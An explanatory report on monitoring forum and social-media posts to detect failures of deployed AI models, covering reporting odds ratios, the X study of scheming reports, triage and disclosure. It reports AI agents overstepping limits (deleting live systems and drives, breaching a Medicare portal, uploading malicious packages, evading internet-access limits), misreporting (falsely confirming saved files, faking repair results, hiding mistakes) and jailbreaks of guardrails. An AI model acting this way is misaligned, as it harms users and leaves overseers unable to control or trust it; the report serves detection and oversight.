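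The tests so far compare a topic with its own past. An operator may also want to know whether one model attracts more complaints of a certain kind than other models. Raw counts are not a fair comparison because popular models attract more complaints about everything.

Drug regulators have a similar problem. They receive reports of suspected side effects but often do not know how many people took the drug without trouble. They therefore use disproportionality analysis, which asks whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. Here is an invented example with coding agents:

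| | Posts about deleted files | Posts about other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | a = 24 | b = 376 |
| All other coding agents | c = 30 | d = 1,570 |

reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (24 × 1,570) ÷ (376 × 30) ≈ 3.3

The odds that a post concerns deleted files are 3.3 times as high for Agent A as for the others. The 95% confidence interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio:

interval = exp(ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

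This gives a range from 1.9 to 5.8. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a 2026 study of two cancer drugs, treats a side effect as disproportionately reported if it has at least three reports and the lower end of the range is above 1. The European Medicines Agency's criteria, as *Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen's Neuropsychiatric Safety* describes them, require five reports. Agent A meets both standards.

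Each report should appear only once in the table. When a report mentions both the side effect of interest and another one, *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* counts it only in cell a. A post about an agent that deleted files and then lied about it would likewise count once, as a deletion.

A change in an agent's popularity alone does not affect the ratio. If Agent A's users triple and behave as before, a and b both triple and the ratio stays at 3.3. Unrelated events can still change the ratio. Suppose an outage brings 400 extra complaints about Agent A, so that b rises to 776. The ratio falls to 1.6 and its lower limit to 0.94, so the signal disappears even though the agent deletes as many files as before. The operator should remove these complaints from the table, or at least calculate the ratio with and without them.

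A high ratio does not show that a model is at fault. The ibuprofen study notes that the method is a screening tool and cannot establish cause. Agent A's users may give it more permissions, or a news story may have made them more likely to post about deletions. A low ratio does not show that a model is safe either, because a model with many complaints of every kind can have an average share of each. Multiple testing is also a problem again, since ten models and twenty kinds of complaint give 200 ratios, and about five of them would have a lower limit above 1 by chance.

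### Detecting new problems in app reviews

The closest precedent in software is research on mobile app reviews. In *Emerging App Issue Identification via Online Joint Sentiment-Topic Tracing*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) looked for problems that became prominent after an update. They define an emerging issue as one that draws negative comments and whose share of reviews rises significantly in the current period after being fairly stable. They used 164,026 reviews of 89 versions of six apps, including YouTube, eBay and the messaging app Viber.

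MERIT builds on an earlier tool called IDEA. Both group reviews by app version instead of by calendar week, so each comparison starts where the software changed. Both also use the topics from the previous three versions to shape those of the current one, which keeps topics recognisable from version to version. MERIT adds a model of which words occur together in short texts, and separates negative topics from positive ones. *AOBTM* (2020) changed only IDEA's topic model, replacing it with one for short reviews.

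MERIT compares the word probabilities of each negative topic between versions, and flags the topic if the difference is more than 1.25 standard deviations above the average for recent versions. Gao and colleagues chose this threshold to flag about 10% of topics, so with 13 topics there is roughly one alarm per version even when the update has broken nothing. The test also measures a change in wording, although the researchers' definition refers to a rise in the share of reviews. If twice as many people complain about the battery in the same words as before, the test may not flag the topic.

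The researchers scored the tools against changelogs, the lists of changes that developers publish with each update. An issue found in the reviews of one version counted as correct if it closely matched an entry in the next version's changelog. The scores were averaged over the six apps, using whole sentences to describe each issue. OLDA is an older method that compares each version only with the one before.

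| Method | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLDA | 41% | 56% | 43% |
| IDEA | 60% | 60% | 59% |
| MERIT | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Precision here is the share of flagged issues that match the changelog. Recall is the share of changelog items that match any topic, including topics that MERIT did not flag. MERIT could therefore have flagged a much smaller share of the problems that developers went on to fix than its 81% recall suggests.

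Changelogs are also an imperfect record of what was wrong. MERIT found complaints about YouTube's full-screen mode in version 11.39, but the fix came more than one version later, so the scoring counted a correct alarm as a mistake. For the keyboard app SwiftKey, MERIT reported a problem with Samsung keyboards, but the changelog listed crashes on "some devices", and the automatic comparison missed the match. Other entries read only "Bug fixes". When two of the researchers checked the YouTube results by hand, precision fell by about five percentage points and recall rose by about four, so the automatic matching does not seem to have distorted the overall score much for that app.

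Like other topic models, MERIT can miss rare problems, and it failed to detect changes that only three reviews had mentioned. The score is also weak evidence of early warning, because developers who fix a problem in the next version may have known about it before the tool detected it.

Sorting posts by version is still worth copying for coding agents, but it is harder for models that providers change without renaming them.

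### Reports of scheming on X

The study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues is a much closer test of monitoring for AI safety. They looked for scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers or users did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained either a term associated with misbehaviour or an expression of alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

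| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed a quick screening by a language model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for credible evidence | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents after deduplication | 698 | 78% |

The screening model was instructed to keep borderline posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts more strictly. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot more plausibly explained by scheming-related behaviour than by an ordinary error, though the researchers accept that some of the evidence may be fake.

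To choose the scoring model, the researchers compared nine models with two human experts on 52 posts. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their combined scores. The 0.77 is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 52 posts to pick the best of the nine models. They also selected those posts deliberately, so the results cannot be used to estimate how many real incidents were among the 182,525 posts that scored below 5.

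Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum to qualify, while 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. Among the exceptions, one agent deleted a live system that held two and a half years of student submissions, and another transferred about $270,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger.

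The main result compares the first and last 32 days:

| Measure | 12 October to 12 November | 9 February to 12 March | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Incidents per 10,000 screened posts | 21 | 60 | 2.9 times |

The growth in incidents is very unlikely to be due to chance. Daily incidents grew by about 47% a month across the whole period, and by about 27% a month when the researchers controlled for the numbers of screened posts and negative posts. Allowing for overdispersion weakened the evidence considerably, raising the p-value from below one in a billion to 0.006, but the trend remained statistically significant.

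Dividing incidents by screened posts cancels out anything that increases both in the same proportion. The ratio would stay the same if more people joined X, or if all kinds of complaints about AI misbehaviour became more common. The baseline overcorrects for viral cases, because the researchers deduplicated the incidents but not the screened posts. A viral case adds one incident and perhaps hundreds of screened posts, which lowers the ratio.

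The baseline does not correct for growth in agent use, which may be the most important cause of the rise in incidents. Screened posts include many complaints about chatbots, whereas many of the incidents involve agents that delete files, run code or exceed their permissions. Suppose agents misbehave at the same rate in March as in October, but people use them 4.9 times as much. Incidents would rise 4.9-fold, while slower growth in complaints about chatbots would hold the baseline down. The period did include the release of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, and of several models built for long tasks. Distinguishing more use from worse behaviour would require estimates of how much people used agents.

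Dividing incidents by general complaints also doesn't correct for changes in the evidence people post. Since 74% of incidents had a score of 5, the minimum to be counted, fuller screenshots could lift many complaints from 4 to 5 without any change in what the models did. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both explanations, along with greater public attention. Their results show that credible public reports increased faster than general complaints, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't establish that models became more inclined to scheme.

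In later counts, the apparent increase depends heavily on which months are compared. The researchers' institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, now runs the project as the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to 新浪网's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) describes July as almost double June. But July's daily rate was about the same as in late winter, when the study counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, provided the method had not changed. June was also a low month. January to May averaged 240 incidents a month, if the observatory's total of 1,664 for 2026 runs to the end of July.

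Neither article gives the number of screened posts for June or July, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise came from more posting. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of the year's cases, so the monthly count could shift considerably if more or fewer of them used agents or posted on X.

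## Checking a signal and deciding whom to tell

An alarm only means that a topic has gained an unusual number of posts. To find out whether a deployed model has really failed, someone has to check the posts, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Read every post in the group, with its replies, and discard any that the filter or topic model put there by mistake.
2. Find the first-hand account, from the person who saw the failure.
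3. Establish the exact model, version and settings.
4. Look for an ordinary cause.
5. Try to reproduce the behaviour with repeated runs.

If the first two checks point to severe, ongoing harm, the operator should warn the provider at once, mark the report as unconfirmed, and then do the remaining checks.

First-hand accounts matter because retellings lose details. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had two first-hand accounts of the highest-scoring incident in the X study, in which an agent attacked a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The volunteer had described the events on his blog, and the agent's owner later published its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. If an account lacks detail, the operator can ask its author for the full log, the request that preceded the failure and the agent's permissions.

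Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*. Model developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it, and where the user is, since laws differ by location. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API or other companies' products. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

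### Ordinary causes

A wrong parameter can make an answer look dangerous, for instance when a low limit on output length cuts off a warning. An update to the wrapper, the software around the model, can change the model's instructions or permissions without changing the model itself. Sending the same request directly to the API helps show whether the wrapper or the model caused the problem. The provider's status page may show an outage at the time of the posts.

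User error often involves a forgotten setting. Claude Code has a mode that accepts edits automatically and lets the agent change any file in the current folder. Under Anthropic's May 2026 bug bounty policy, users who turn this mode on are responsible for the consequences. A post complaining that Claude changed files without asking may describe this mode working as designed.

A failure with an ordinary cause may still need to be reported. If a wrapper update removed a permission prompt and agents then deleted people's files, the failure is real, but the wrapper's maker needs to hear about it first.

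### Reproducing the failure

The tester should work on an isolated computer with copies of the files and no real passwords, and restore the same starting state before each run. Many runs are necessary because a model can handle the same request correctly 99 times and fail once. If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, then:

chance of n clean runs in a row = (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, a tester who stops after 20 runs has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about 299 runs (log(0.05) ÷ log(0.99)).

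| True failure rate | Chance that 20 runs are all clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Even a 1% rate matters at scale. If the same conditions arise in 100,000 sessions a day, it means about 1,000 failures a day.

The formula assumes that runs are independent. If the API returns a stored answer, or a temperature of zero makes every answer nearly identical, 300 runs may provide little more evidence than one. Clean runs are also evidence only about the conditions tested, and the original failure may have needed a long conversation or an unusual file. The provider may also have since fixed the fault without announcing it. The result should therefore be recorded as "not reproduced in 300 runs", with the date and settings, rather than as "false".

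Investigators who reproduce a failure still need to compare the old and new versions before blaming an update. Suppose the failure occurs in 3 of 300 runs on the new version and in none of 300 on the old one. If both versions had the same failure rate, all three failures would still occur on the new version about 12% of the time. With six failures in 600 runs on the new version and none in 600 on the old one, that chance falls to about 1.5%.

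### False and exaggerated evidence

Anyone can edit a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to shared chats much more reliable, because users cannot alter them, but these links are rarely available for coding agents. A genuine transcript can also mislead if the user told the model to play a role or if the caption exaggerates what the transcript shows. The researchers told their scoring model to give lower scores to jokes, memes and promotional posts, and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. They suggest contacting the poster when more certainty is needed.

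Polished AI prose is weak evidence of fraud, since many developers let a model write up their bug reports, but the model may also invent a cause or part of the log. Anthropic may close false or purely theoretical reports written by AI, and requires people to validate a finding themselves before submitting it. A monitor can at least check that the version in a log existed on the log's date and that the commands and error messages are real.

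Coordinated complaints are harder to recognise. New accounts, reused screenshots and silence when someone asks for details are suspicious, but a burst of similar posts within an hour could come from either coordination or an outage. Counting pieces of evidence instead of accounts helps. Ten accounts that share one screenshot count as one piece of evidence, while three developers with their own logs count as three.

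### Grading the evidence

Shaffer Shane and colleagues graded each post from 0 to 9:

| Score | What the post contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or a joke, an advertisement or a hypothetical |
| 1 | Clearly an ordinary error, a misunderstanding or misuse by the user |
| 2 | A claim of scheming without evidence |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an ordinary error is at least as plausible |
| 4 | Evidence of unusual behaviour, with gaps or unclear context |
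| 5 | Clear evidence that points away from an ordinary error, but partial, minor or slightly doubtful |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of multi-step or notably covert behaviour |
| 8 | As 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour |

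The two human experts' agreement of 0.70 is conventionally called "substantial", but they still disagreed at times, so one reader's score of 4 or 5 is a weak basis for keeping or dropping a post. Models repeated their own scores more reliably, with agreement of 0.81 to 0.98 across three runs, but a model can make the same mistake in every run.

The scale suits a study of scheming better than a general safety monitor. A fully documented accident in which an agent erased a clinic's records would score 1, because it is clearly an ordinary error. The researchers' model scored harm separately, but a general monitor also needs an evidence grade that does not depend on motive. The grades could be, from weakest to strongest, a bare claim, a partial log, a complete log, a second independent case and a reproduced failure.

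A model's motive is often impossible to establish. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved a user's files to disk. The files existed only in its context window, the text it can currently take into account, and were lost when the software condensed the conversation. The model may have deliberately misled the user or failed to distinguish the two kinds of storage. In another incident, Google's Antigravity coding tool misread a request to clear a cache and erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor comprehension could explain most of the severe harms they found.

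A model's own explanation is weak evidence of why it failed, because its stated reasons may not be what produced its behaviour. One agent that had faked the results of a repair said it did so "so you'd stop being angry". Experiments can narrow the possible causes. A tester could repeat the file-saving task with and without a visible error message reporting that the save had failed. If the false confirmations disappear when the message is visible, the model probably lacked the information. If they continue, missing information is a less likely explanation, although the model may still be overlooking the message.

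### Triage by severity and reversibility

The order in which an operator handles signals should depend on how bad the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. Most of the harm in the X study was limited because programmers could restore files from backups or earlier versions. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard triage process for AI incidents, and note that reporters may not know at first whether the damage is repairable. It is safer to assume that it isn't until someone has actually restored the data. A small team could use this schedule:

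| | Someone has undone the harm | Permanent or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | Weekly review | Within two working days |
| Severe harm | Same day | At once, before trying to reproduce it |

The number of posts is a poor guide to either question. The agent that deleted a user's emails drew 112 posts, largely because the story was dramatic. Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage when it deleted and rebuilt part of the company's own cloud systems, but the people who knew most about it were employees, and confidentiality keeps many such witnesses from posting. A leaked password may have only one witness, and a single post is enough for an attacker to find the password. Post counts become useful later, when the operator wants to know how many users to warn.

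### Where to send a confirmed signal

| Route | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Faults in its model or product, especially guardrail bypasses | May not act, and seldom warns competitors |
| Security coordinator, such as CERT | Flaws that affect several companies | Mainly handles software vulnerabilities |
| Incident database | Harm or near-harm that others can learn from | Cannot repair anything |
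| Regulator or government agency | Severe harm, or a provider that does not respond | Often covers only certain kinds of incident |
| The public | Dangers that users can avoid themselves | Can spread errors and attack methods |

Statutory deadlines apply to companies, so an outside monitor that writes to a regulator does so voluntarily. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three, including CERT's and the AI Incident Database's, accept anonymous reports. Their own tool, FLARE-AI, is designed to send one report to several recipients, but it does not produce the forms that particular regulators require.

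Providers' reporting channels have narrow rules. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers harmful actions by agents if the report shows plausible and material harm. When someone else's text hijacks a user's agent, the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues. The programme excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its guardrails), though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them on subjects such as biological risk.

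Anthropic's main bounty also excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. The company asks reporters to email those instead, with enough detail to replicate the problem. Its list of voluntary commitments gives a different address for the same purpose, so a careful reporter might use both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a separate programme has accepted cybersecurity-related jailbreaks of that model since the end of June.

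Sexual images of children need separate treatment, whether real or AI-generated. Possessing them or submitting them as evidence may be a crime, and few reporting systems explain this. The operator should not save or forward them, and should follow the national authority's instructions for reporting them.

### Guardrail bypasses and the case for telling the provider first

A working bypass should normally go to the provider first, because only the provider can repair the guardrail and publication gives attackers the method. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks adds up scores for how much the technique helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A public technique gets the full score on the last point, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. A monitor usually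 finds a bypass in a post that is already public, but an obscure thread reaches fewer attackers than a published alert that links to it, so the operator should leave the method and the link out of anything it publishes. The operator also should not test the bypass more than necessary to show that it exists.

The report should also state what the bypass lets people do that existing tools don't. In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past guardrails on Claude Fable 5 and made it identify software vulnerabilities. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. Anthropic's later tests found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's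 Fable* (2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report described. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing Fable 5 with other models would have been useful from the start. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, writes that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so nobody can tell whether an earlier private report would have prevented the suspension.

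Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more legitimate programming requests. People monitoring forums should expect more complaints about wrongly blocked requests after a fix like this.

The main objection to private reporting is that companies can ignore it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Public pressure can work faster. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite an incident with Replit's coding agent that first surfaced on X and forced the company to update the product.

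Anthropic's rules for incoming and outgoing reports differ, which supports the objection. In its bounty policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until the company confirms it in writing. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no date for confirming or fixing the problem. When Anthropic reports flaws to others, it uses deadlines and generally waits 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details.

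A monitor can set its own deadlines after reading the terms of any programme it submits to. It tells the provider when it will bring in a coordinator such as CERT, and when, after that, it will publish a description of the risk that leaves out the method. If attackers are already using the bypass, the operator should not wait for either date before telling users which feature to switch off.

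## How much earlier forum posts appear than official reports

Forum posts are most useful if they appear well before the first official account, because checking a signal takes time. Several well-documented cases from 2022 and 2026 show that public evidence can exist months earlier, but that a single early post or log is seldom enough to justify an alarm.

### The complaint about "Sidney"

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sidney. Mollman (2023) writes in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that the chatbot became rude when the user compared it to a robot named Sofia. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and that the user was "alone and powerless".

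In February 2023, Microsoft launched a version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot that behaved in much the same way. The New York Times's front page carried a conversation in which the chatbot told a columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft then confirmed that Sydney (its spelling) was a precursor of the new Bing. On 21 February, 90 days after the complaint in India, a Microsoft vice-president admitted in a blog post that very long chats could produce answers "in a tone that we did not intend".

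A monitor probably could not have raised an alarm during those 90 days. Mollman and Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, both cite only that one thread, so it would not have met a rule that requires five similar posts in a week. Someone reading every serious complaint might have noticed it, but would have had little evidence that it was real. Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, and the AI expert Gary Marcus at first thought the thread was a hoax. The best reason to believe it was its resemblance to the Bing conversations, which happened only later.

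The complaint was on Microsoft's own website, where a company representative answered it but had "no idea what's going on", in the words of Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the thread in February. Microsoft had been testing the chatbot in India since late 2020 and says it used what it learned there in its work on Bing, so other employees may already have known about the behaviour. An outside monitor could have helped only by getting the complaint to the right team.

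The Sidney thread appeared on a Microsoft forum for ordinary customers, so it is not evidence about developer forums. Neither is the Replit case, which first surfaced on X. Researchers who study old cases may also find that the original posts are gone. Microsoft's forum has gone offline, as Willison noted in July 2025, and only an archived copy of the thread remains.

### Incidents with no users to complain

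In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament:

- **19 June:** An agent researching medical spending breaks into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
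- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after reviewing billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability.

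OpenAI said in its email it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The government then made the breach public, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

The timeline includes no public post from before OpenAI's email. One could exist, because the documents are officials' correspondence and not a search of the internet, but few people could have written it, since the agent was internal to OpenAI and had no customers. Nothing in the timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion.

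Many of the incidents that OpenAI published in 2026 involved models in training, which have no outside users who could complain on a forum. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that six cases published on 16 September all arose during training or evaluation. They included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission. By 16 October, when *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described a further batch, the company had published 19 cases. OpenAI rated two of the new ones "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. These cases don't count against forum monitoring of deployed models, but they do mean that a lack of forum complaints is no evidence that a company's internal agents are behaving well.

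### Public traces that did not mention AI

An internal agent can still affect people outside the company, who may then write about it. On 11 May 2026, someone uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a site where programmers share Ruby code. The next day, Maciej Mensfeld of the site's security team announced on X that it was dealing with a major attack and had paused new registrations. On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that internal OpenAI agents had probably written the packages.

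Mensfeld's post appeared 122 days before the first public account that linked the attack to AI. But the post doesn't mention AI, so a search for complaints about language models, like the one in the X study of scheming, would have missed it.

Even someone who found the post would have struggled to explain the attack. Kitts and colleagues based their analysis entirely on the public packages, some of which had "oai" in their names and code that looked machine-written. A suspicious reader could have noticed both clues in May. In a blog post, Willison (2026) finds another clue more convincing: the packages and the agents that attacked disused wikis used similar tricks to fetch similar files, and OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. The known activity on the wikis began on 24 May, after Mensfeld wrote his post, so nobody could have made that comparison at the time.

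Even earlier evidence comes from urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses for security threats. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, found that AI agents had used the service to get around limits on their internet access. They date this activity to 6 March 2026 at the latest, 201 days before they published their findings. The scans also show agents targeting the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. The agent in the Medicare case had tried to get data from the same institute before turning to the Medicare portal. The June scans came a day or two after the breach, too late to prevent it but three months before the public heard of it. However, these scans were log entries that nobody had complained about.

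| Case | First public trace | Where it appeared | Provider's acknowledgement | First public account of the AI's role | Obstacle to an earlier alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidney | 23 November 2022 | Customer support forum | By 21 February 2023 | The complaint itself | One post, hard to verify |
| urlquery.net scans | 6 March 2026 or earlier | Public scan logs | Not known | 23 September 2026 | No post |
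| RubyGems | 12 May 2026 | X | None to RubyGems before 11 September 2026 | 11 September 2026 | Post did not mention AI |
| Medicare | None in the released documents | None | 10 September 2026, by private email | By 24 September 2026 | No post |

To catch such attacks, a monitor would have to follow security notices from package sites and other online services, even notices that do not mention AI. Most of them will concern human attackers, so treating each one as a warning sign would overwhelm the readers. It would take less work to store the notices separately and search them again whenever someone documents a new incident involving agents. Such a search could have led a monitor to the RubyGems packages because of their resemblance to the wiki attack.

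### Developers who found a compromised package

The best example of early warning on a developer forum concerns ordinary software rather than a language model. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on Ultralytics, a widely used AI package, in which someone published versions that secretly installed a cryptocurrency miner. Developers on GitHub soon reported a discrepancy in the package on PyPI, the main site for downloading Python code. Users of other projects that relied on Ultralytics independently found the miner running. Developers used the main thread, which drew more than 150 interactions, to work out what had happened and share ways to limit the damage.

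The suspect package was unusually easy to check because anyone could download and inspect it. A language model's failure may occur in one run out of a hundred, and people who read about it cannot look inside the model, so several developers would usually take longer to confirm the same fault.

Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study in which disclosure through vulnerability databases took up to 392 days. This is the maximum, so the typical delay could be much shorter, and it doesn't show when the first forum post appeared. They find that security posts about AI projects have grown much faster than entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but this compares only counts, so it doesn't show whether the posts came first.

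### From "months to days"

Rowe and colleagues make the boldest claim about speed, concluding that their method of analysing Reddit posts cuts the time to detect harms "from months to days". Their main evidence is about 8,500 posts from people grieving over AI companions that a company had changed or withdrawn. More than half came from three communities, two devoted to ChatGPT and one to Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters.

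Weekly counts of these posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew the older GPT-4o. They rose again in February 2026, when the company retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller rises followed Character.AI's age restrictions in October 2025 and its removal of older chat models in April and May 2026.

The companies had made all these changes themselves, so neither they nor their users needed a monitor to detect them. A monitor could still have shown how users reacted, since a company planning to retire a model may not expect some customers to mourn it. But OpenAI briefly brought GPT-4o back after users protested in August 2025, so it had noticed the reaction without the researchers' help.

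The "months" in the claim are also vague. Rowe and colleagues contrast their method with incident databases and with expert lists of harms that take months or years to revise. They do not match any of the spikes to the date of a database entry or a first news article, so there is no lead time to measure. The comparison with expert lists especially favors their method, since nobody revises such a list to raise an alarm.

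Their other example of a sudden change is from early 2026, when posts about agents' privacy and security failures increased steeply as OpenClaw and similar tools spread. They chart these posts by month, which is too coarse to show whether the failures were detected within days.

The study also used information that nobody had at the time of the events. The researchers chose their 1,000 communities using 60 days of posts from May and June 2026, the end of the period they studied, so a monitor operating in August 2025 might have followed different communities. It would also have had no category called "Grief from AI Companion Discontinuation", because the language model derived the categories later from the collected posts. The posts did appear within days, but a monitor running at the time might not have picked them out.

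Rowe and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper. They describe their method as a way to look for problems that deserve closer study, and they leave it to future work to test whether users' worries reliably precede harm.

### Evidence from drug safety

Drug regulators have tested a very similar idea. Patients discuss side effects online, often without formally reporting them, so researchers hoped social media would reveal new side effects before official reports did. The most thorough test came from WEB-RADR, a European research project.

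Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, studied 75 drugs using two lists of side effects that authorities or companies had recognised. One contained 62 drug label changes by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the other contained 200 safety signals that experts had validated. Each side effect had an index date, which is when it became officially known.

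The researchers then collected Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015, 4.3 million for the drugs on the longer list and 2.0 million for those on the shorter one. A program picked out the drugs and symptoms in each post. The researchers applied several detection methods, including disproportionality measures and simple counts, both to this data and to VigiBase, a large international database of suspected side effects.

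They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen real side effect above a randomly chosen drug-symptom pair with no established link. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Measure | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 200 validated signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
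| Accuracy on the 62 label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Validated signals detected before the index date, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes detected before the index date, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

Social media did no better than guessing, so the 31 early detections are weak evidence that it gives early warning. A method that flags drug-symptom pairs at random will flag some real side effects before their index dates, along with a similar share of the false ones. Caster and colleagues concluded that broad monitoring of Twitter and Facebook performed poorly with the methods then available and should not displace other drug-safety work.

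The result for drug side effects does not carry over directly to language models. It was hard for social media posts to appear before VigiBase reports because doctors and patients had an established way to report side effects. AI incident databases depend heavily on the press, so it is easier for forum posts to appear before their reports. A log pasted into a GitHub issue is also better evidence than most tweets that mention a headache.

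### Replies to the WEB-RADR study

The main criticism is that the program recognised side effects mostly by string matching, which looks for words from a fixed list. Patients often use other words, such as "I can't stop running to the loo" for diarrhoea. Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, call the approach extremely basic even for its time and argue that it severely weakens the study's conclusion.

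Later tools recognise harmful experiences much better. Science News' *Can AI spot harmful health side effects on social media?* describes Waldo, an AI tool that searched more than 430,000 old Reddit posts about cannabis and flagged over 28,000. Researchers checked 250 of these and confirmed 86%. But they did not test whether the posts came before any official warning, so Waldo may have found only problems that doctors already knew about.

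Golder and colleagues reviewed 60 studies, published since 2017, that compared social media with another source. Of these, 47 supported using social media in addition to traditional methods. The evidence on timing is thinner, since they list only ten studies that compared dates. They report that nine found side effects earlier on social media and three concluded that routine monitoring would not help. These counts are slightly inconsistent, because they total twelve studies rather than ten.

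At least one of the nine is a doubtful success. *Evaluation of Facebook and Twitter Monitoring to Detect Safety Signals* (Pierce, Bouri and colleagues, 2017) found social media posts about two real safety problems. In one case the first post appeared before the FDA's own database produced a signal, and in the other the database was first. Golder and colleagues list this study simply as "earlier", but mention that a previous review had put it among the studies with negative or modest results. Counting studies for and against is therefore a poor way to settle the question, because two reviews could count the same evenly split result on opposite sides.

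Golder and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies they counted, and they warn that many studies draw general conclusions from a few cases. Only 13 of the 60 studies tried to separate people's own experiences from other mentions. That matters for timing because an early post may repeat a rumour or mention a feared side effect that the poster never had.

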